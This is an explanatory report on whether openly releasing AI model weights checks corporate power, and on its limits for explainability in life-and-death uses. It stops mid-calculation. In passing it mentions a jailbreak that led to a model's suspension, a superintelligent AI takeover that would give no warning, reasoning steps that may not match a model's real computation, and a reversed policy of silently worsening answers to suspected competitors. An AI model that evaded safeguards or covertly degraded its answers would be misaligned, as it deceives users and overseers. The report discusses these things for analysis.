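# Open release of advanced AI as a check on corporate power, and its limits for safety and explainability

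## What is being proposed, and what does it mean to release an AI system openly?

Open release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that its developer publishes at least the system's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Some people propose releasing the most advanced systems this way so that a few companies do not control them. Others respond that publishing a trained system does not show why it makes the decisions it does, which matters most where lives are at stake. Judging either position requires knowing what a developer publishes with a model and what it keeps private.

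### Training, weights and fine-tuning

Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, as "an enormous collection of numbers". These numbers are called weights, or parameters. To run the model, a computer turns the input text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of simple calculations, which produce a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The computer picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model can be written as a function f(x; w), where x is the input, w is the weights, and f is the architecture, the fixed plan of the calculations.

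Programmers write f by hand, but training sets the weights w. Training starts from arbitrary weights, has the model predict the next token of a real text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats the last two steps over trillions of tokens.

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes the full training sequence in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of its six models has about 375 billion weights. It learned most of what it knows in a first stage of training on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A second stage, on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, taught it to handle longer documents. The team then trained separate versions for five kinds of work by reinforcement learning, in which a checking program scores the model's attempts and training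 favours the successful ones. It merged the five into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. The result is a set of files totalling 758 gigabytes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it can change the model a great deal. The Chinese company Z.ai built its GLM-5.3 on the same base model as the earlier GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to later training. On one test of work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3, according to the company's own model card, *GLM-5.3*. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can also retrain it, for purposes the developer never intended. White-box access means being able to inspect and alter a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. With a closed model, which outsiders reach only through its owner's website, app or programming interface, the owner decides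 how much of this to allow, which is usually very little.

### What a developer can publish

Besides a model's weights, a developer can publish the training code, the training data, intermediate versions (checkpoints), documentation, and a licence that sets out what others may do with the released material. Most releases of frontier models include only a few of these components.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. The company calls the model open-source, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It also released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, such as tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It did not release the training data, which DeepLearning.AI's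 *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* had listed as undisclosed when Moonshot announced the model. The same publisher's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a similar account of GLM-5.3.

Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is a much fuller release. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they published the "model flow", their term for every stage, checkpoint and data point that went into the models. The models are under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*.

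| Component | Closed model | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secret | Final version | Final version | Final version and intermediate checkpoints |
| Code | Secret | Code for running the model, some training infrastructure | Runs on publicly available software | Data processing, training and evaluation |
| Training data | Secret | Not published | Not published | Published, with the larger pools from which the developers selected it |
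| Documentation | Whatever the company chooses | Technical report | Model card, technical report on the GLM-5 series | Technical report and training logs |
| Licence | Terms of service | Free for most uses; large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | Unannounced at launch (GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence) | Apache 2.0 |

Kimi K3's users have f and w in the formula, so they can compute the output for any input, but they cannot find out where w came from. With Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues point out, researchers can trace the model's reasoning text back to the data behind it. The Olmo models are small, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but K2-Horizon shows that a developer can publish a larger model just as fully, with 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints for the six models together. Outsiders must still regenerate the data for K2-Horizon's later training stages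 by running the team's published programs.

A developer can add components to a release later but cannot take any back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models: an owner can publish a closed model at any time, but no one can undo the publication.

### The Open Source AI Definition, and claims that fall short of it

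The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The Open Source Initiative asks for terms that let anyone use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little if the necessary parts are missing, so the definition also lists what a developer must supply:

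- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system;
- the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- the parameters, that is the weights and other settings.

For the first item, the definition requires a full description of all the data but lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* justifies this partly on the grounds that hospitals cannot publish patient records, so privacy law would otherwise shut open-source AI out of health care. Critics wanted all training data published and argued that anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. OSI replied that this requirement would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Both sides have a point, but the compromise is odd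 for patients, because medicine is the field where outsiders will most often have to rely on a description of the data.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models while OSI was drafting it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft) and Mixtral (Mistral) failed because components were missing or the legal terms were too restrictive. OSI calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, also lists IBM's Granite as non-compliant.

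Kimi K3's licence alone keeps it from meeting the OSI definition, under which nobody should have to ask permission to use a model. The terms on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, let anyone use, change and sell the model free of charge, with two conditions for big businesses. A company that sells access to language models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months. A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name Kimi K3 prominently. These conditions would affect a large cloud company but not a small clinic.

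The word "open" is often used loosely. In its card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai calls the model "open-weights" in one sentence and claims an "open-source" record in the next. Yet Z.ai staff contributed to the framework by Tse and colleagues, which states that most frontier models labelled "open source" are only open-weight. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, use "open-washing" for the deliberate form, in which companies market a system as open in order to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers, while withholding the parts that outsiders would need for real scrutiny.

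The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford have run since 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell to 40 points out of 100, from 58 the year before, and companies were most opaque about their training data and the computing power they used. Meta, which became known for publishing the weights of its Llama models, dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall is due to a change in the scoring. The index team changed the criteria for 2025 and made several of them stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, so the two years are not strictly comparable. The 2025 scores can still be compared with each other, and Meta scored below that year's average despite its reputation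 for open weights.

### Two senses of corporate capture

The proposal aims to prevent corporate capture, a phrase people use for two different things. The first is that a few firms own the best models and the chips and data centres that run them, and collect the revenue. The second is that companies influence the people who write and enforce the rules, so that regulation comes to serve the companies it was meant to restrain.

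Open release affects ownership, at least of the models, more directly than it affects influence. Tse and colleagues note that published models let regulators and civil society run their own tests, which would make officials less dependent on what companies tell them. But a firm that publishes its weights can lobby as hard as one that does not, and if Smith and colleagues are right about open-washing, a reputation for openness is useful in lobbying. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, complains that leaders of closed-model companies criticise their open competitors as inherently risky, and it sees government restriction of open models as the greater danger. If lawmakers restricted open models because closed-model companies pressed them to, that would be capture in the second sense, though the companies could still be right about the risk.

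### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

The objection to the proposal depends on three ideas that are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help decide who receives a scarce drug, and refuses a patient based on the model's output.

Transparency is outsiders' access to the system's components and to the facts about how its developer made it and how the hospital used it. The patient's lawyer has this access if she can download the weights, read the training records and see what data the hospital entered. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the model's internal computation produces its outputs. A researcher would make the model more interpretable by showing which internal patterns respond to kidney disease and how they make the model more likely to advise against the drug, though the patient might not understand the findings. An explanation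 of the decision is a true account of why the system gave this output in the patient's case, in terms she can understand. For example, she might be told that the system advised against the drug because of her last kidney test and would have recommended treatment if the result had been normal.

Each of these can exist without the others. The lawyer could have every file and still have no explanation, because the output depends on billions of unlabeled numbers at once. A hospital with a simple scoring rule could give the patient a true reason and keep the rule secret from everyone else. And an account that sounds right is not an explanation unless it matches what the system did. Olmo 3's reasoning versions, for example, write out intermediate steps before they answer, but those steps may not accurately describe the computation. The steps alone don't support the claim in The Decoder's *OLMo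 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* that users can see exactly how the model reaches its conclusions.

In an article on open weights, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) says that weights alone are insufficient for health care, autonomous vehicles and financial underwriting, and it proposes publishing the rest of the pipeline as well. That would increase transparency and help auditors look for bias in the data. But in its FAQ, OSI describes large language models as developing their behaviour in ways that are often "unpredictable and inexplicable", and publishing more data does not by itself change that.

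### The two arguments

The proposal comes down to the following steps:

1. Exclusive control of advanced AI gives whoever holds it power over others.
2. As long as the most advanced models are closed, that control stays with a few firms.
3. Publishing a model ends the exclusivity, because anyone can then run it, study it and change it.
4. Therefore, publishing advanced models takes this power away from the few firms.

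Most of the dispute is about the third step. Tse and colleagues defend it, and count lower barriers to entry and a wider spread of capability among the benefits of open weights (Z.ai sells access to its own open-weight models, so it has an interest in the answer). Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because the cost of training and running large models still favours firms with chips and data centres, and selective openness can strengthen a firm's control over standards. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, reserves one valuable use, large-scale hosting, for companies that have an agreement with the owner. Step 4 only describes an effect, so the conclusion that "developers should publish" also requires the premise that spreading this power justifies whatever harm publication does.

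The objection is shorter:

1. If a decision can cost a person their life, those responsible must be able to explain it.
2. Publishing the weights of a learned model does not explain its decisions.
3. Therefore, publishing a model's weights does not make it fit for life-and-death decisions.

The first step is easier to dispute, because a doctor might accept solid proof that a system works instead of an explanation of how it works. The second step is a claim about current knowledge, and research could overturn it.

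Even if the objection is sound, it does not refute the proposal, because the proposal concerns how widely people share control over a technology, while the objection concerns what a hospital owes a patient it refuses to treat. A legislature could act on both by encouraging developers to publish their models and forbidding hospitals to let any model, published or not, decide on treatment without an explanation. The objection refutes only a stronger claim, which OSI's article comes close to making, that enough openness makes a system accountable for such decisions. It does not support keeping models closed, since a patient whom a closed model turns down has no explanation either, and her lawyer cannot examine the weights.

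## Who has argued for open release as a defence against control by a few, and who has answered them?

OpenAI, which now concentrates on closed models, made the best-known early case for open AI. Most later arguments on both sides repeat, correct or oppose what its founders said in 2015.

### OpenAI's founding case

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, correspondence made public largely through a later lawsuit between the two men. In December they announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with a billion dollars in pledges. OpenAI's founding statement (2015) described AI as an extension of individual human wills that everyone should share as broadly and evenly as possible. OpenAI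 promised to share any patents and to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code. The statement does not mention trained weights, which are now the centre of the debate.

MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's founders as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", the word that limited the promise.

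When Altman and Musk explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy, he asked whether they would also be arming a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single dominant system that went wrong. The founders were claiming both that wide distribution stops any one company from dominating and that it protects everyone against misuse. Several of their critics accepted the first claim but rejected the second.

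### The objection from safety

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined people in 1920 who feared one nation would monopolise the atomic bomb, and so sent every household instructions for building an unstable one from car parts.

He imagines a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral skips the testing and so works faster. Dr. Good can win only by being well ahead. Publishing the work gives up that lead, because anyone less careful, such as Dr. Amoral, can download it and switch it on while the tests are still running.

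Alexander's argument depends on two conditions. One is a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI too quick for anyone to react. The other is that such a system is hard to control. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have roughly equal AIs and OpenAI's plan makes sense.

He was less persuasive about corporate power, which he thought was a small danger by comparison. He pointed out that Microsoft once seemed likely to dominate computing before Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments break up companies that grow too strong. The second point assumes that the companies have not captured the government, which advocates of openness doubt.

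The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness against Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and he expected the scale of computing resources to matter for the first human-level AI. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna reported disagreement among fellow safety researchers and called the fear of concentrated power justified.

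Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, privately took a position close to Alexander's. In a 2016 email quoted by Willison (2024), he reasoned that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

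The public learned of this exchange eight years later, when Musk sued OpenAI for having become, in all but name, a closed subsidiary of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024), and the company published the emails in its defence. OpenAI chose which emails to release, so they are not a neutral record. In the same post, OpenAI (2024) said it had also changed direction because it needed more money. The non-profit had raised less than 45 million dollars from Musk and more than 90 million from other donors, far short of the billion it had announced, and by early 2017 its leaders believed they would need billions every year for computing power. A company that needs that much money has a reason to sell access to its models, whatever it thinks about safety. Safety concerns and the need for money both favoured secrecy, and the emails do not show how much each mattered.

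### Bostrom's two problems

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) was the first long academic treatment of the question, and the journal Global Policy accepted it for publication in 2017. Bostrom used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He assessed its long-term effects on the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and on the political problem, which is how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good.

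He argues that openness makes the control problem harder because it tightens the race between developers. A safety mechanism might take six months to build and test after the rest of a system is finished, or make the system run a hundred times slower. Only a developer with a long lead can accept such a delay or handicap, and openness shortens leads by giving rivals the same code. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. However, outsiders who can examine a system may correct its developer's wishful thinking about safety.

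Bostrom also doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw and fail together.

On the political problem, he agreed with OpenAI that openness makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits. But he thought it could strengthen or weaken existing powers, depending on what is scarce. If ideas are scarce, openness helps small groups. He illustrated this with a model he called too simple to be realistic. In it, each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate *r* per year, and an AI requires *k* such ideas. Within *y* years, a lone researcher finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* researchers finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The group's chance of finding all *k* ideas, divided by the individual's, is (*q*/*p*)^*k*.

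For example, if *ry* = 0.1 and the group has ten members, the individual has about a 10% chance of finding each idea and the group has about a 63% chance. If three ideas are missing and everyone works in secret, the group is about 290 times as likely as the individual to succeed. If two of the three are already public, the group is less than 7 times as likely.

If computing power is scarce, publishing the ideas gives everyone the same algorithms, so influence depends on hardware, which depends on existing wealth and state power. Bostrom did not know which resource would be the bottleneck, but he thought a single firm was more likely to pull far ahead through a secret discovery than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

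He tentatively concluded that almost any kind of openness was desirable in the near term, and that openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good in the long term too. He worried that as AI became more advanced, openness about code and science could take away a careful developer's chance to slow down.

### The charge of regulatory capture

By 2023 governments were considering rules for advanced AI, and the argument for openness moved from who owns the technology to who writes its rules. That July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a very dangerous path. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, told the Australian Financial Review in October that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to SiliconANGLE (2023),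 he expected licensing requirements for AI to crush innovation, though he favoured "thoughtful regulation". In LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* he calls the fear a weapon for lobbyists seeking laws that would damage the open-source community. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also accused the heads of leading laboratories of seeking regulatory capture.

Ng points to a real incentive. A licence that costs the same for everyone is a small expense for Google but may be unaffordable for a volunteer project. Still, a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Ng's charge also doesn't apply well to people such as Alexander and Bostrom, who raised the same fears without a model to sell.

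Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, also from 2023, relied less on motive. It conceded that bad actors can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect against society-wide harm naive at best. This argument revives the second of OpenAI's founding claims, but relies on scrutiny by outsiders rather than on Altman's many AIs.

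### Meta's changes of course

In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also said openness suited Meta commercially, because its business did not rely on selling access to models and it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, as it had depended on Apple's.

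The second argument holds only while open release suits the developer's business plan. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. In July it signed a public letter supporting open weights, and in August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. People who had downloaded Llama kept it throughout, but they had no claim on its successor, and nobody outside the company had a vote on whether it would be open. OpenAI's history is similar. A voluntary release gives the public a lasting copy of one model, but that copy gradually falls behind if the developer closes the next one.

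### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The events of June 2026 brought governments into an argument that had mostly been about companies. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

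Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

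Access returned at the end of the month. Bove (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the interval was spent working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Advocates of open release can cite the suspension as evidence. A model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable in one evening, whereas no order to the developer could have removed a copy from a hospital's own computers. But such an order would have been just as ineffective against that copy if the officials had been right about the danger.

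### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

In mid-July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that investors were alarmed and officials in Washington talked of cracking down on Chinese AI. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI.

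In 2015 Altman talked about empowering individuals, but the signatories talk mostly about organisations, which can use open weights to keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that closed models are themselves a security risk, because if society relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure and may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

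Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply in which Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. He thinks publishing weights hardly affects that risk, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for an army. His secondary fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He considers open weights potentially riskier in this respect, but sees no use in denying them to American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

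Part of the dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer with fewer chips can use it to approach the quality of a stronger model.

| Issue | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on open-weight models | Against | Against |
| Access, competition and customers' control | Open weights improve all three | Agrees, on competition "at least for some use cases" |
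| Control after release | The developer loses it, and modified versions are hard to trace | Agrees, and adds that monitoring and safeguards are very difficult |
| Effect on safety research | More people can find flaws and develop safeguards | Not necessarily; the opposite is at least as likely |
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Wide access may help attackers more, above all in biology |
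| Distillation | A legitimate technique; narrow laws should deal with unlawful copying | Also wants targeted laws, and a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Testing | Favour evaluation, and protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Chips for China | Not mentioned | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment |

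The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Evidence could narrow their main factual disagreement, which is over whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The harder disagreement is over what to do before that evidence is available. The signatories want no restrictions until harm has been demonstrated. Amodei wants tests first, because he worries that people could use capable models to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to put in place.

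Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails such a test. He calls open-weight models a public good if they "don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander notes in August that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers could not publish a model that failed, mandatory testing would in effect ban the strongest open models, even though Amodei opposes banning open models as a whole.

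Both positions suit the people who hold them. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that anyone who runs an open model needs chips, which Nvidia sells, and that the closed laboratories that are big Nvidia customers are trying to depend on it less. Replit, another signatory, builds its product on other companies' models and would welcome cheaper ones. She suggests that OpenAI may want to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and limits on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors. Yet Amodei argued against a ban on Chinese open models, even though he observes that it would have protected Anthropic more directly. This counts somewhat against the simplest version of Ng's charge.

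Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, signed the letter, and its chief technology officer answered Amodei at greater length in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian argues that a closed developer's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. This is only partly convincing, because a criminal can open an account, and Anthropic monitors Fable's users to catch people who misuse it. Krikorian argues more convincingly that many of the laboratories publishing strong open models are largely beyond the US government's reach, so an American rule would not stop them.

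He also warns his own side that power is moving from models to the software around them, which determines what an application can access, remember and do. One developer can use an open model to build a scam-call operation, while another uses the same model to build a nurse's advice line. If a few companies own the surrounding software, customers may find it as hard to leave them as before, even when the model is free.

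### Why Alexander now fears openness less

Alexander published a second essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten a month after the letter. He is now neutral. He expects open-weight AI to be unsustainable in the long run, but he does not want to spend effort on banning it, and he takes corporate power more seriously than he did in 2015. He writes that open weights might make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs".

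He gives a technical reason for the change. In 2015 he and others assumed that advanced AI would consist of clever algorithms, so anyone who obtained them could become a leading laboratory. Advanced AI turned out to depend on enormous computing power. He argues that people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it. He also estimates that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the closed models were safe and an open one was dangerous, that lead would leave some time to prepare.

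Later training can improve a released model, so "cannot improve on it" is too strong. Z.ai sharply raised GLM's scores this way on an unchanged base model, although Z.ai is a well-equipped company, not a hobbyist. Most downloaders still cannot train the next frontier model from scratch. This makes open release less frightening than Alexander once thought, but also a weaker remedy for concentrated power. Bostrom had described this situation, in which everyone has the algorithms and the owners of the hardware have the advantage.

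Alexander's other reason is political. He thinks societies resist preparing for disasters and then react strongly to the first small one. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, some companies to lose billions, and governments to step in long before the internet collapses. He reasons similarly about bioterrorism, since AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. But he admits that attacks are so rare that a small one might not come in time to serve as a warning. He would act early only against a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning.

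Under this plan, a ban after the first attack could stop new releases and shut down commercial hosting, but it could not recall the copies already on people's computers. Waiting is therefore safest if the last model published before the ban is only moderately dangerous, and nobody can guarantee that when capabilities are rising quickly.

### The criticism that neither camp touches ownership

On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Many readers saw this letter as the opposite of the one on open weights.

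Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the two letters fit together. Following the first would embed adaptable models throughout the economy and public life. Following the second could make the few companies that build the most advanced systems indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules. The result would be two tiers, with AI everywhere and corporate power intact. Scott is guessing at where the letters lead, and the employees who signed the second did not ask for their employers to write the rules. But the list of signatories to the first supports him on one point, because it includes companies that sell chips, cloud computing and software. These companies have little to fear from free models, which increase demand for what they sell.

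The investor and computer scientist Andy Konwinski comes closer to meeting this criticism. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and he rejects unconditional openness. He objects to a handful of companies deciding who may do research at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would give scientists frontier-scale computing power as well as access to the models. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories.

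## Does publishing the weights take power away from the largest companies?

Usage and price data can partly test Scott's suspicion that open weights leave corporate power intact. A company has power over its customers when it can raise prices, change its terms or withdraw the service and they have no alternative. Publishing a model weakens this kind of power, but has less effect on the power that comes from owning what everyone needs to build and run AI, whichever model they choose.

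### How publication weakens a supplier

A business that uses a closed model depends on the model's owner for every answer, while one that has downloaded the weights can run the model on its own machines or move it from one hosting company to another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), together with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, spent seven months studying how three American companies use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no agreement with any Chinese developer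 and has never paid one, so Alibaba can't raise Airbnb's prices or cut off its service.

Switching models can still be slow. DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The owner of a closed model could exploit such a delay by raising the price, but the developer of a downloaded model can't, because the customer's copy keeps working.

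Publication also creates competition on price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, explain that only a closed model's owner and its cloud partners can sell access to it, so customers pay for both the model and the computing. Anyone can host an open model, so companies such as Groq and Together AI offer the same models and compete on speed and price, which pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models, and found that closed models there cost about six times as much as open ones on average.

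Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* makes a more dramatic comparison, between DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8, at $25, which is 89 times as much. But part of the gap between two particular models may reflect their quality, so an average over many models better shows how competition among hosts affects prices.

Other companies can also turn a published model into a product. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Anysphere could then offer its own model alongside its suppliers' models without paying for the most expensive stage of training. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility", according to Uren (2026), who reviewed the committees' report for Lawfare.

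Finally, users can keep running a published model after its developer changes policy, as Llama's users could when Meta did not release the weights of its next model. Their own government can still restrict how they use it. Mint reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from the systems of US federal civilian agencies, and that the committees want to bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contracts. Under that wider ban, a contractor could still run its copy of Qwen, but not for government work. Anysphere has told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, even though nobody can take away its copy of Kimi K2.5.

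### What the largest companies keep

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that openness by itself does not significantly challenge the concentration of power in the technology industry. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and build on a model, but argue that a few companies still hold the resources needed to make a large model from scratch and to run one for the public.

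The most important of these resources is computing power. Even non-commercial developers who publish everything usually rent their computers from the large technology companies. Widder and colleagues name one exception, the French supercomputer Jean Zay, on which the BigScience project trained its BLOOM model. Running a model can cost more than training it, because the developer trains it once but needs computing power for every answer. A financial analysis they cite put the cost of the infrastructure for adding ChatGPT to Microsoft's Bing search engine at $4 billion.

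Data is less scarce than computing power but takes a lot of work to prepare. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but a developer must then clean it, remove duplicates and combine it with better sources. BigScience assembled 498 datasets for BLOOM and filtered them partly by hand. A company that publishes only its weights keeps all of this work to itself. Skilled staff are another advantage. The hosting companies that Nagle and Yue describe employ specialists to write software that gets more answers per second out of each chip, and a hospital's IT department would struggle to match them.

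Widder and colleagues also argue that openness can strengthen the company that practises it. Their main examples are PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software frameworks in which most developers build AI models. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow. When researchers and students learn a company's framework, the company can easily absorb what they make. It also benefits from outsiders' unpaid improvements. TensorFlow works especially well with Google's own chips, which it rents out, so the free software brings in paying customers.

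Closed-model companies also have the advantage of already reaching the public. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which US models had 81% of the market by app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. The figure compares countries, not open and closed models, but the most popular American apps, such as ChatGPT, run on closed models. People who already have one of these apps may never find out that a free model would work as well for them.

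The developer also decides whether to publish its next model, and on what terms. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some newer Chinese licences, such as Kimi K3's, require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

Writing in August 2023, Widder and colleagues drew most of their examples of corporate openness from Meta and Google, which were already dominant. They said little about companies with few chips that publish a strong model to take customers from the leaders, which is roughly what DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have done since. Their account of computing power remains more accurate, as the cost of running one of these newer models shows.

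### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up 4 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, the weights fill

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

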